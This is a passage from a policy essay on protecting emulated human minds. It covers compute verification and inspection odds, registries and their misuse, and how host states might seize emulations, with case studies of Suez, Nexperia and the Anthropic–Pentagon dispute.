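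The simplest check is a register of chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. But a count can fail even when the chips' own manufacturer does it. Nvidia sold AI servers to Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. American officials suspected Megaspeed of diverting chips to China. In October 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had "counted every one", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Nvidia CEO says ties with Megaspeed were normal* (2026). In December he told senators that Nvidia's staff had found no evidence of diversion at Megaspeed's Malaysian sites, but that some equipment had still been in boxes. IANS's *Nvidia halted Megaspeed sales after chip checks* (2026)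 reports that Nvidia had stopped shipments after learning that Megaspeed seemed unwilling to let its staff look inside some of the boxes.

Huang said he hadn't believed Megaspeed was diverting chips. But he acknowledged that some Nvidia chips had reached China, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *Jensen Huang acknowledges some Nvidia chips were diverted to China*. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Remote access is a problem even for a perfect count, because someone in another country can control what a correctly registered chip runs.

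Hosts could also report their workloads. Under what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data centre lists what its chips have done, lets inspectors verify the list, and shows that too few chip-hours remain for a violation. This suits large AI training runs, which use enormous numbers of chip-hours. For emulation, the margin of error matters much more. A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors could account for 99% of them, the rest would still run a copy for:

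720,000 chip-hours ÷ 20,000 chips = 36 hours

Inspectors can check reported AI work by repeating some of it on computers that both sides trust. Repeating an hour of Ruth's work would mean making another copy of her live through it. The host would also have to keep a recording of everything she saw and heard, and the inspectors would need 20,000 trusted chips of their own. They could repeat just a few seconds, but that would still require handing her template to another organisation.

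Remote attestation would avoid this, as long as nobody had stolen the chips' signing keys. Power meters don't require inspectors to trust the host's chips, but they provide weaker evidence. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, explain that the energy a calculation uses depends on the number format, the voltage and where the data is stored, all of which the operator controls. A host could do its declared work efficiently, claim that the work used more power than it did, and use the difference for hidden work. They find that power readings alone limit hidden computing only weakly, but that the limit becomes much tighter if inspectors can repeat the declared work, which is the step that would be so troubling with Ruth.

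A meter can do better if it only has to recognise one kind of work. AI training usually alternates between heavy calculation and communication about once a second. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), by the same researchers, used that rhythm in simulations to catch at least 96% of undisguised training runs, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. An emulation wouldn't necessarily have such a rhythm, and nobody has run one to check.

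*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes keeping evidence of everything that passes between a group of computers and the outside world. That would probably expose a template arriving over the network, but not one delivered on drives. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) would go further by requiring countries to switch off any AI chips that inspectors couldn't adequately verify. A host running people on those chips would have to pause everyone because of uncertainty about one person.

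### Finding a hidden data centre

None of these checks works on a building that inspectors don't know about. Wong expects a malicious emulation's electricity use to reveal it, and this might be right at first, since 20,000 H100-equivalents would draw roughly 20 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) finds that sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable, largely because satellites can see their unusual cooling equipment. This threshold rests on a single analysis of satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten think it is impossible to rule out a deliberately hidden site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents, which is enough for one to ten copies at the lowest estimate of what each needs.

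They also estimate that around a million AI chips have no traceable owner. If these were all H100-equivalents and somebody gathered them, they could run about 50 copies.

A tenfold improvement in efficiency would make hidden copies much harder to find, because a site with 1,000 chips uses cooling units like those on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave ordinary processors out of their analysis, but an emulation might run very slowly on thousands of ordinary servers without using any registered AI chips. Even at a hundredth of human speed, an hour's interrogation would take only about four days.

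Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for secret buildings. This makes sense for emulation too, especially if inspectors also track the fast memory that AI chips use, since only three companies make that memory. But tracking new chips wouldn't find those already missing.

### Why nuclear accounting works better for chips than for minds

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons. For each part of a plant, inspectors add arrivals to the opening stock, subtract departures, and compare the result with the amount actually there, which will be smaller if somebody has stolen plutonium. They also use seals and cameras to watch the material between visits.

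Somebody can steal Ruth's template by copying it and leaving the original in place, so an inventory would show nothing missing. The stolen copy uses no electricity until somebody runs it. Nuclear accounting methods therefore work much better for chips, which are physical objects made in a few factories, than for templates. But a missing chip is less suspicious than a missing kilogram of plutonium, because chips have thousands of innocent uses. The closest match to counting copies of an emulation is monitoring every running copy of an AI model, which Scher and Thiergart consider difficult. They suggest keeping the model inside a secure data centre and monitoring that building closely. The same approach would suit Ruth's template, as long as it had never leaked.

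Nuclear accounting is also subject to measurement errors. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. A plant that handled 8,000 kilograms a year and measured it to within 1% could lose track of 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors can also miss secret work at sites they visit. The IAEA regularly checked declared material at Tuwaitha in Iraq, but inspectors discovered only after the 1991 Gulf War that some of Iraq's nuclear weapons work had taken place there. Countries then agreed on a protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but accepting it is voluntary.

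### The odds of a random inspection

Suppose that 1,000 data centres are large enough to run emulations, ten of them hide copies, and inspectors visit 100 at random. The chance of finding at least one of the ten is:

1 − (900/1000 × 899/999 × … × 891/991) ≈ 65%

A thousand is a realistic number of sites, since Koopmanschap and Barten cite a 2023 estimate that 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 megawatts. If the hidden copies stayed where they were, a second round of 100 random visits would raise the chance of detection to 88%.

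These odds are good for discovering that somebody is cheating, but poor for rescuing a particular person. If the dissident is at one of the ten sites, each round has a 10% chance of reaching them. The calculation also assumes that an inspector who enters the right building always finds the copy. If inspectors miss half of what they look for, the chance of catching anyone in the first round falls to about 40%. With even an hour's warning, a host could clear the chips before the inspectors arrived.

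More efficient software would make random visits much less useful. If smaller sites could host people and inspectors had 10,000 sites to choose from, 100 visits would have only about a 10% chance of reaching any of the ten. Inspectors would then depend on tips, but a site that needed only a few loyal technicians would have few potential whistleblowers. Inspectors could also question the registered copies, although Ruth would be unable to tell whether another Ruth was running in the next room.

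### Shulman's inspectors

Emulated people could also do the inspecting. In his 2010 paper, Shulman imagines two governments that distrust each other, each staffed by copies of its own loyal group of emulations. They form joint inspection teams and let them into their territory. The inspectors run inside an open-source program that protects them from tampering, and all of them see the same sensory feeds. Each can independently warn the outside world about a violation, but only through short, public messages, which leave little room for a secret code. The governments regularly reset the inspectors to earlier saved states so they can't carry military secrets home.

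Countries often refuse inspections that might reveal too much, and this is a clever answer to that problem. But it depends on the host being unable to tamper with the inspectors' program, even though the host may own the chips. It also needs inspectors whose loyalties stay the same and who accept being erased. Because the inspectors are reset, a host could try a slightly different deception every day, and they would know about earlier attempts only if somebody had mentioned them in a public message.

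Resetting two inspectors every day at each of 1,000 sites would mean about 730,000 erasures a year, each ending a stretch of somebody's experience. An inspector might have agreed to this before being copied, but a copy that changed its mind couldn't leave, because it would know the secrets that the reset was meant to protect. Storing the copy's final state would spare its life, but it would also preserve those secrets.

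Running 2,000 emulated inspectors would also take roughly as many AI chips as the world will have at the end of 2026. AI inspectors would need much less computing power. Scher and Thiergart suggest using an AI system that both sides trust, though they say this depends on favourable progress in AI.

The teams Shulman proposes would do much more than count copies, because they would test everyone in the world for treaty violations. He acknowledges that a state able to assign a loyal copy to watch each resident could create a permanent totalitarian government. An emulation treaty could limit inspectors to data centres, but governments might be tempted to use them elsewhere.

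### What AI developers have to disclose

Existing AI disclosure rules focus mostly on how dangerous a model is and much less on how many copies are running. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that American state laws and rules abroad are converging on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks, which explain how they will manage serious risks. California's law, in force since January 2026, also requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. An emulation host could satisfy rules like these with a well-written policy while running fifty undisclosed copies of Ruth.

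At the federal level, six companies signed a White House commitment in September 2026 that includes independent audits and internal controls. *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball, 2026) describes it as self-regulation. The companies are due to hire outside auditors by 31 December and have January deadlines for control standards and board reviews, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). But the agreement is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026), so a company would not break the law by dismissing its auditor.

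Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, compare three proposals that would go further. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models:

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before releasing an advanced model |
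| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Binding standards, and possible limits on how fast capabilities grow |

None of these proposals is law. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what a registry would need, because its evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before the companies used them internally. A resident inspector at an emulation host could likewise see copies start, rather than read about them afterwards as an auditor would. But most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to begin, and a government could also use its resident inspectors to find a particular person.

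Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told the Senate in September that transparency will keep falling short without binding federal standards. A registry of emulations would fall short for the same reason. It might show that a host was running fifty copies of the same person, but nobody could make the host stop unless the law limited the number of copies.

### Who acts on a violation

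Much of the research also stops at detection. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open what should follow it. Baker and colleagues suggest gradually harsher responses to ambiguous evidence: asking for an explanation, investigating, demanding more intrusive checks, pausing the computers and imposing partial penalties. Their options for serious violations by a country include sanctions and even cyber or military attacks, which they hope would deter violations without being used. But bombing an emulation host could destroy the people the attackers wanted to save.

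A pause is a better response for emulations because the people inside lose only time. An order to pause should require the host to save every copy before stopping it. Otherwise the host could delete an illegal copy, who would be a person, to destroy the evidence. Within one country, a court could give the order and send the saved copies to another host.

It may be impossible to enforce registration between countries. In 1992 the IAEA found that North Korea's account of its plutonium didn't match the evidence, and the next year North Korea refused to let inspectors visit two suspected waste sites. The IAEA reported this to the UN Security Council, where any of five countries can veto action. Inspections had caught the discrepancy, but other governments couldn't agree on a response that would stop the programme, and North Korea tested a nuclear weapon in 2006.

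Whoever keeps the registry shouldn't also control whether emulations run. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve enforcement when the same technology can both monitor chips and disable them. Without that rule, someone who captured the registry could invent a violation and pause every copy of an opponent.

### Falsifying the registry, or using it as a list

A captor might need help only from the host's managers and a few technicians to hide a copy at a registered site. If separate organisations kept the registry, read the power meters and checked the contracts, the captor would also have to deceive or corrupt them. A public log that nobody could edit would stop the registry's staff from deleting an entry, though it couldn't stop a host from making a false one.

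A registry would make large abuses easier to notice than small ones. Inspectors would probably catch a host that secretly gave half its chips to unregistered copies for a year, but they could easily miss a single interrogation. If they found a false entry, the licensing body could cancel the host's licences and move its registered templates. The registry would also show where else to look for copies of the same person, though not where a thief had sent an unregistered duplicate.

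A hostile government could also use a complete registry to find out whose emulations exist, where they are and who has the power to consent for them. The Netherlands kept detailed population records that included religion, and after the German invasion in 1940 the occupiers used them to find Jews. In March 1943 members of the resistance attacked Amsterdam's registry office to destroy its files. Police with a registry of emulations could go directly to the data centre that held a person.

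Baker and colleagues consider a milder version of this danger, in which an enemy uses declarations of who owns AI chips to choose military targets. They point out that the US and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite a similar risk. But Ruth can't retaliate against an attack, as either of those countries could.

The registry could reduce the danger by publishing only totals for each host and recording people by number. Key holders in several countries could control the list matching numbers to names, and open one entry at a time when a court or the person's advocate asked. Inspectors could still count copies and notice when one number appeared too often. But while only a few dozen people had been scanned, a government might work out most of the names from news reports, hospital records and obituaries.

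## Would any arrangement survive seizure by the host state?

If Ruth's host breaks its charter, her trustees can go to court, and if the host ignores the court, police can go to the data centre to enforce the ruling. Property rights and registries also depend on judges and police to enforce them. Those judges and police answer to the state where the computers are, so if that state wants Ruth's template, there may be nobody to stop it.

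The proposals disagree more sharply on this question than on any other, and their aims are hard to reconcile. Bostrom wants an AI company that its own government would find hard to seize. Forethought sees some safety in a company that its government can seize, because that government can stop the company from becoming a government itself.

### Lawful ways to take control

The most open method of seizure is nationalisation, in which a law transfers a company to the state, usually with compensation. The money would go to the owners of Ruth's host, and Ruth would get a new host she hadn't chosen. Even if she owned her own scan, a government might be able to take it and pay her heirs.

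Emergency production laws let a government direct companies without taking ownership of them. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. Congress let the Act's original power to requisition property lapse in 1953, and it is unsettled whether the remaining powers could force a company to drop conditions on how customers use its products. But an urgent order for 20,000 chips could force Ruth's host to take her off its machines, even if nobody touched her template.

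Presidents can also claim more power than they have. In April 1952 Harry Truman seized most of America's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. Less than two months later the Supreme Court ruled that he had needed authority from Congress, and the owners got their mills back. A court could not undo the seizure of a template as completely as it did the seizure of the mills.

Secrecy orders are harder to resist because outsiders may never hear of them. In early 2025 the British government ordered Apple to provide a way into its customers' encrypted backups, and the law forbade Apple to reveal the order. The public learned of it from a newspaper. Rather than build one, Apple stopped offering its strongest backup encryption in Britain. A similar order could make Ruth's host start a copy of her for questioning and forbid its staff to tell her trustees.

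A government can also weaken a company's defences before seizing it. Bostrom counts on influential foreign shareholders to oppose a seizure, but he notes that American officials can already block foreign investors or restrict their votes and access to information. Export controls could stop Ruth's host from sending her template abroad when she most needed to leave.

### The Suez Canal Company

In a speech on 26 July 1956, Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, mentioned Ferdinand de Lesseps, the builder of the Suez Canal. The name was a signal for Egyptian teams to occupy the offices of the Suez Canal Company, which they did while Nasser was still speaking.

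The Suez Canal Company had several of the protections that Bostrom recommends. The British government owned 44% of it and French investors held most of the rest. Its head office was in Paris, it kept a lot of money abroad, and its concession ran until 1968. But it was legally an Egyptian company, and the canal was in Egypt. In the nationalisation law, Egypt promised to pay shareholders the latest Paris market price for their shares and threatened to imprison employees who left their posts.

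The owners could still refuse to hand over their foreign assets, and for a while many ships kept paying tolls in London and Paris. The company also tried to show that Egypt couldn't run the canal without the company's experts. Most of the foreign pilots walked out in September, but Egyptian pilots and new recruits kept the ships moving. Britain, France and Israel then invaded, but withdrew under pressure from the US and other countries. In 1958 Egypt agreed to pay about 28 million Egyptian pounds in compensation, and the company kept its foreign assets.

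The shareholders therefore did reasonably well, although they lost the canal. A similar settlement would suit an investor in Ruth's host much better than it would suit Ruth. The pilots' walkout also suggests that a shortage of emulation experts may not deter a government, because running a finished template might need only a few technicians, even though building one takes rare skills.

### Nexperia

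Nexperia, a chipmaker based in the Netherlands and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes simple chips, many of them for cars. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister used a 1952 emergency supply law to bar Nexperia, for up to a year, from moving assets or replacing managers without his approval. He said bad management was putting European technology and production at risk. Within days, at the request of some of Nexperia's own executives, a business court in Amsterdam suspended the chief executive, who was also Wingtech's founder. The court also put almost all of Wingtech's shares in Nexperia under an administrator's control, so Wingtech still owned the company but could no longer run it.

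China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations. About 70% of the company's shipments had come from its plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*. Carmakers soon ran short of chips. The minister suspended his order in November, after seven weeks, but the court's measures stayed in force, so Wingtech did not regain control of Nexperia.

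The dispute has continued through 2026. In July the two governments agreed to create good conditions for the companies to settle it, according to Wang's *China, Netherlands urge Nexperia talks as Wingtech warns of 1H loss* (2026). But by September a Dongguan court had frozen 2.1 billion yuan (about $300 million) of assets in China, which Yicai Global's *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia’s China Assets Amid Control Battle* describes as fresh leverage for Wingtech. In November the Amsterdam court put new restrictions on Wingtech, whose shares had fallen more than 70% since January, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*. The court-appointed officials overseeing Nexperia now plan to ask investors whether they would buy a stake, possibly a majority. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) adds that Wingtech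 accuses them of proposing to separate the Chinese operations, while they deny planning to divide the company.

In practice, each government has gained power over the part of Nexperia on its own territory. If Nexperia had been an emulation company with copies of Ruth's template in both countries, either government could have run her.

### Anthropic and the Department of Defense

The American government's dispute with Anthropic began over a contract. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, was using Anthropic's AI model Claude under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to "all lawful uses" of the model. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two.

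The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California describes what followed. On 24 February 2026 Hegseth, the defense secretary, gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, and required the company to keep serving the department for up to six months. He never carried out the threat to use the Defense Production Act.

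Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two laws, and the courts disagreed. The judge in California, Rita Lin, suspended the measures in March and ruled against most of them on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism without giving it a proper chance to respond, and that Hegseth had no power to order the contractors' boycott. She also said the department was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, two to one. That lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring it from defence work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026).

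On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, argues that the dispute couldn't have happened this way in Europe. The Nexperia case suggests that European governments have other methods.

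Anthropic could refuse to sign, go to court and offer to help the department switch to another supplier. It had much less power over the models it had already delivered. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic couldn't alter or shut down those models, or see what the department asked them. Anthropic's restrictions on their use existed only in the contract. If a government agency held Ruth's template on its own machines under a licence that forbade interrogation, her licensing body would be in the same position.

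The Washington court had also refused in April to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with the military during a conflict. Judges would presumably give more weight to a person's captivity, but somebody would first have to tell them about it.

### Spreading data centres over several countries

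Bostrom hopes that having some of a company's data centres abroad might deter the US from trying to seize the rest, and that if it didn't, other governments could seize whatever was on their soil. The Nexperia case is only weak evidence for deterrence. China's control of the Dongguan plant probably helped persuade the Dutch minister to suspend his order, but it didn't stop him from issuing it.

Dispersal, then, makes seizing a company costly, but for Ruth it matters where her template is. A government that seizes a data centre without her template gets nothing from her, so she would be safest with encrypted backups in several countries and a readable template only where she was running.

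Her host couldn't evacuate that template once police were on the way, because sending a file that size could take about a month. The host could instead destroy the local decryption key in seconds, leaving the police with unreadable files, and restart her abroad from her latest backup. But this would stop the running copy, and the restarted Ruth would remember nothing since that backup.

### Kill switches

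Forethought's plan for an international AI project includes kill switches, which the founding countries' leaders could use to shut down the machines if the US took them over. In Bostrom's version, each partner country has a cryptographic key and regularly sends the data centres a signed message, and the machines run only while enough messages arrive. If there were nine countries and the machines needed four messages, at least six countries would have to stop sending messages to shut the machines down.

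Machines that shut down when an expected message fails to arrive are better protected against seizure than machines that shut down on command, because soldiers who hold the building can cut its cables and block any command. But a damaged cable could also shut down machines that nobody had seized. If messages are due once a month, a government that seizes the machines just after one arrives can use them for nearly a month. Daily messages would cut that to a day, which is still long enough to question a dissident, but would make accidental shutdowns more likely.

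A kill switch therefore doesn't prevent seizure. It could make a long occupation useless, but only if the captor can't replace the parts that check the messages. A government would have the whole building and plenty of time to work on them.

The switch would also stop the emulated people. If it only cut the power, every copy would lose everything since its last saved state, and a copy with no saved state would be gone. Erasing the templates as well would kill anyone who had no backup elsewhere. It would be better to save everyone first in encrypted form and divide the keys among holders abroad, so that the captor had only files it couldn't open.

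Whoever can stop a data centre can also blackmail it. A partner government might threaten to switch off everyone in the building unless the host handed over one of its exiles. Suppose that each of nine governments has a 2% chance of making such a threat in any year. If any one of them could use the switch alone, the chance of at least one threat would be:

1 − 0.98⁹ ≈ 17% a year

If six countries had to act together and each decided independently, the chance that all six would do so would be less than one in 100 million. Allies don't decide independently, so the real chance would be higher, but requiring several countries to act together is still much safer.

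The captor could also use the people inside as hostages. It could keep a hundred innocent people running alongside the dissident, and the partners might not be willing to stop them all. They would be more willing if the switch saved everyone's state before stopping them.

Getting a powerful government to accept a foreign kill switch might be the hardest part. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department's other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over it. The judges who upheld the designation thought the department reasonably feared that Anthropic might change Claude's design to stop it from performing military tasks. A government this worried about an American supplier would probably not let nine leaders, eight of them foreign, switch off its data centres.

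### Treaties and foreign chips

Investment treaties let foreign investors take a government to international arbitration if it seizes their property without fair compensation. The treaties generally allow a state to expropriate property for a public purpose as long as it pays compensation, and a state can still refuse to pay. In 2014 arbitrators ordered Russia to pay about $50 billion to the former majority shareholders of Yukos, an oil company it had broken up a decade earlier. The Dutch Supreme Court rejected Russia's last challenge in October 2025, but Russia has refused to pay.

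These treaties would also compensate the investors in Ruth's host and do nothing for her. Estonia has a more useful agreement with Luxembourg, where it keeps backups of important government records in a data centre. Luxembourg has agreed by treaty not to enter the premises without Estonia's permission. Its police could still force their way in, but that would violate an agreement with another government, which has more ways to respond than a company does. A similar "embassy" for templates could protect Ruth from the country where she was stored, as long as she trusted the country that ran the embassy.

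Foreign chips offer a slower kind of protection. If allies carried out the threat in Forethought's plan to withhold chipmaking machines, they could limit what a captor built next, but the chips in a seized data centre would keep working. Suppose a captor takes 40,000 chips, needs 20,000 to run one copy, and loses 10% of the remaining chips to faults each year:

40,000 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 21,300

The captor could run the copy for more than six years without buying any chips. Dependence on foreign suppliers can also fade. After Nexperia's European side stopped sending silicon wafers to Dongguan in October 2025, the Chinese side began looking for other sources, and by September 2026 it had restarted the plant. A chip embargo hinders a government that wants to seize an emulation and run thousands of copies, but it hardly matters to one that wants a single person's secrets.

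### When a government should be able to take control

Seizure may sometimes be justified. Suppose Ruth's host is secretly running fifty copies of a loyal officer to prepare a coup. An elected government should be able to send in the police that night, but the defences against seizure would hinder them.

Some critics think private companies already have too much control. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that Anthropic may criticise the government and refuse its business. But he argues that Judge Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a company the military depends on reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. Forethought argues more broadly that company boards were not designed to govern political power, and that a chief executive with advanced AI could outwit or ignore the board. It also expects that if a private company were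 about to build AGI, a government would step in anyway, but in haste and without its allies. Planning for public control in advance could therefore be safer than trying to rule it out.

Public control is hard to tell apart from capture by a faction inside the government. Winning an election isn't enough to show the difference, because an elected leader can belong to the faction. The government's plans for the facility are a more useful test. To stop an abusive host, the government needs to enter the building, pause the copies and move the templates somewhere safe, all of which it can do without starting or questioning any emulations. A faction would have to start or question them to get loyal deputies or a dissident's secrets. An emergency law could therefore give the government custody of templates without permission to run them, and leave the decryption keys with people outside its control.

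An epidemic would be one hard case, because a government might have good reasons to want the advice of an emulated virologist who was in storage. The law could let her advocate ask a court to start one copy, explain the emergency to her and let her choose whether to help.

Custody could also be a way to silence people, so a pause should end after perhaps two weeks unless a court renews it after hearing from an advocate for the people inside. The Dutch minister's order had a fixed end date, and he withdrew it early, though a court had taken over most of its functions by then. The government should also have to write down its reasons before it acts. Judge Lin found that the four-page memorandum justifying the measures against Anthropic was dated after two of the three measures.

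A faction that controlled the legislature and the courts could meet all these conditions. It could pass the emergency law, publish its reasons and have friendly judges renew the pause every two weeks. On paper, the seizure might look just like a rescue. Ruth's safety would then depend on whether enough of the keys to her template were in countries the faction couldn't control.
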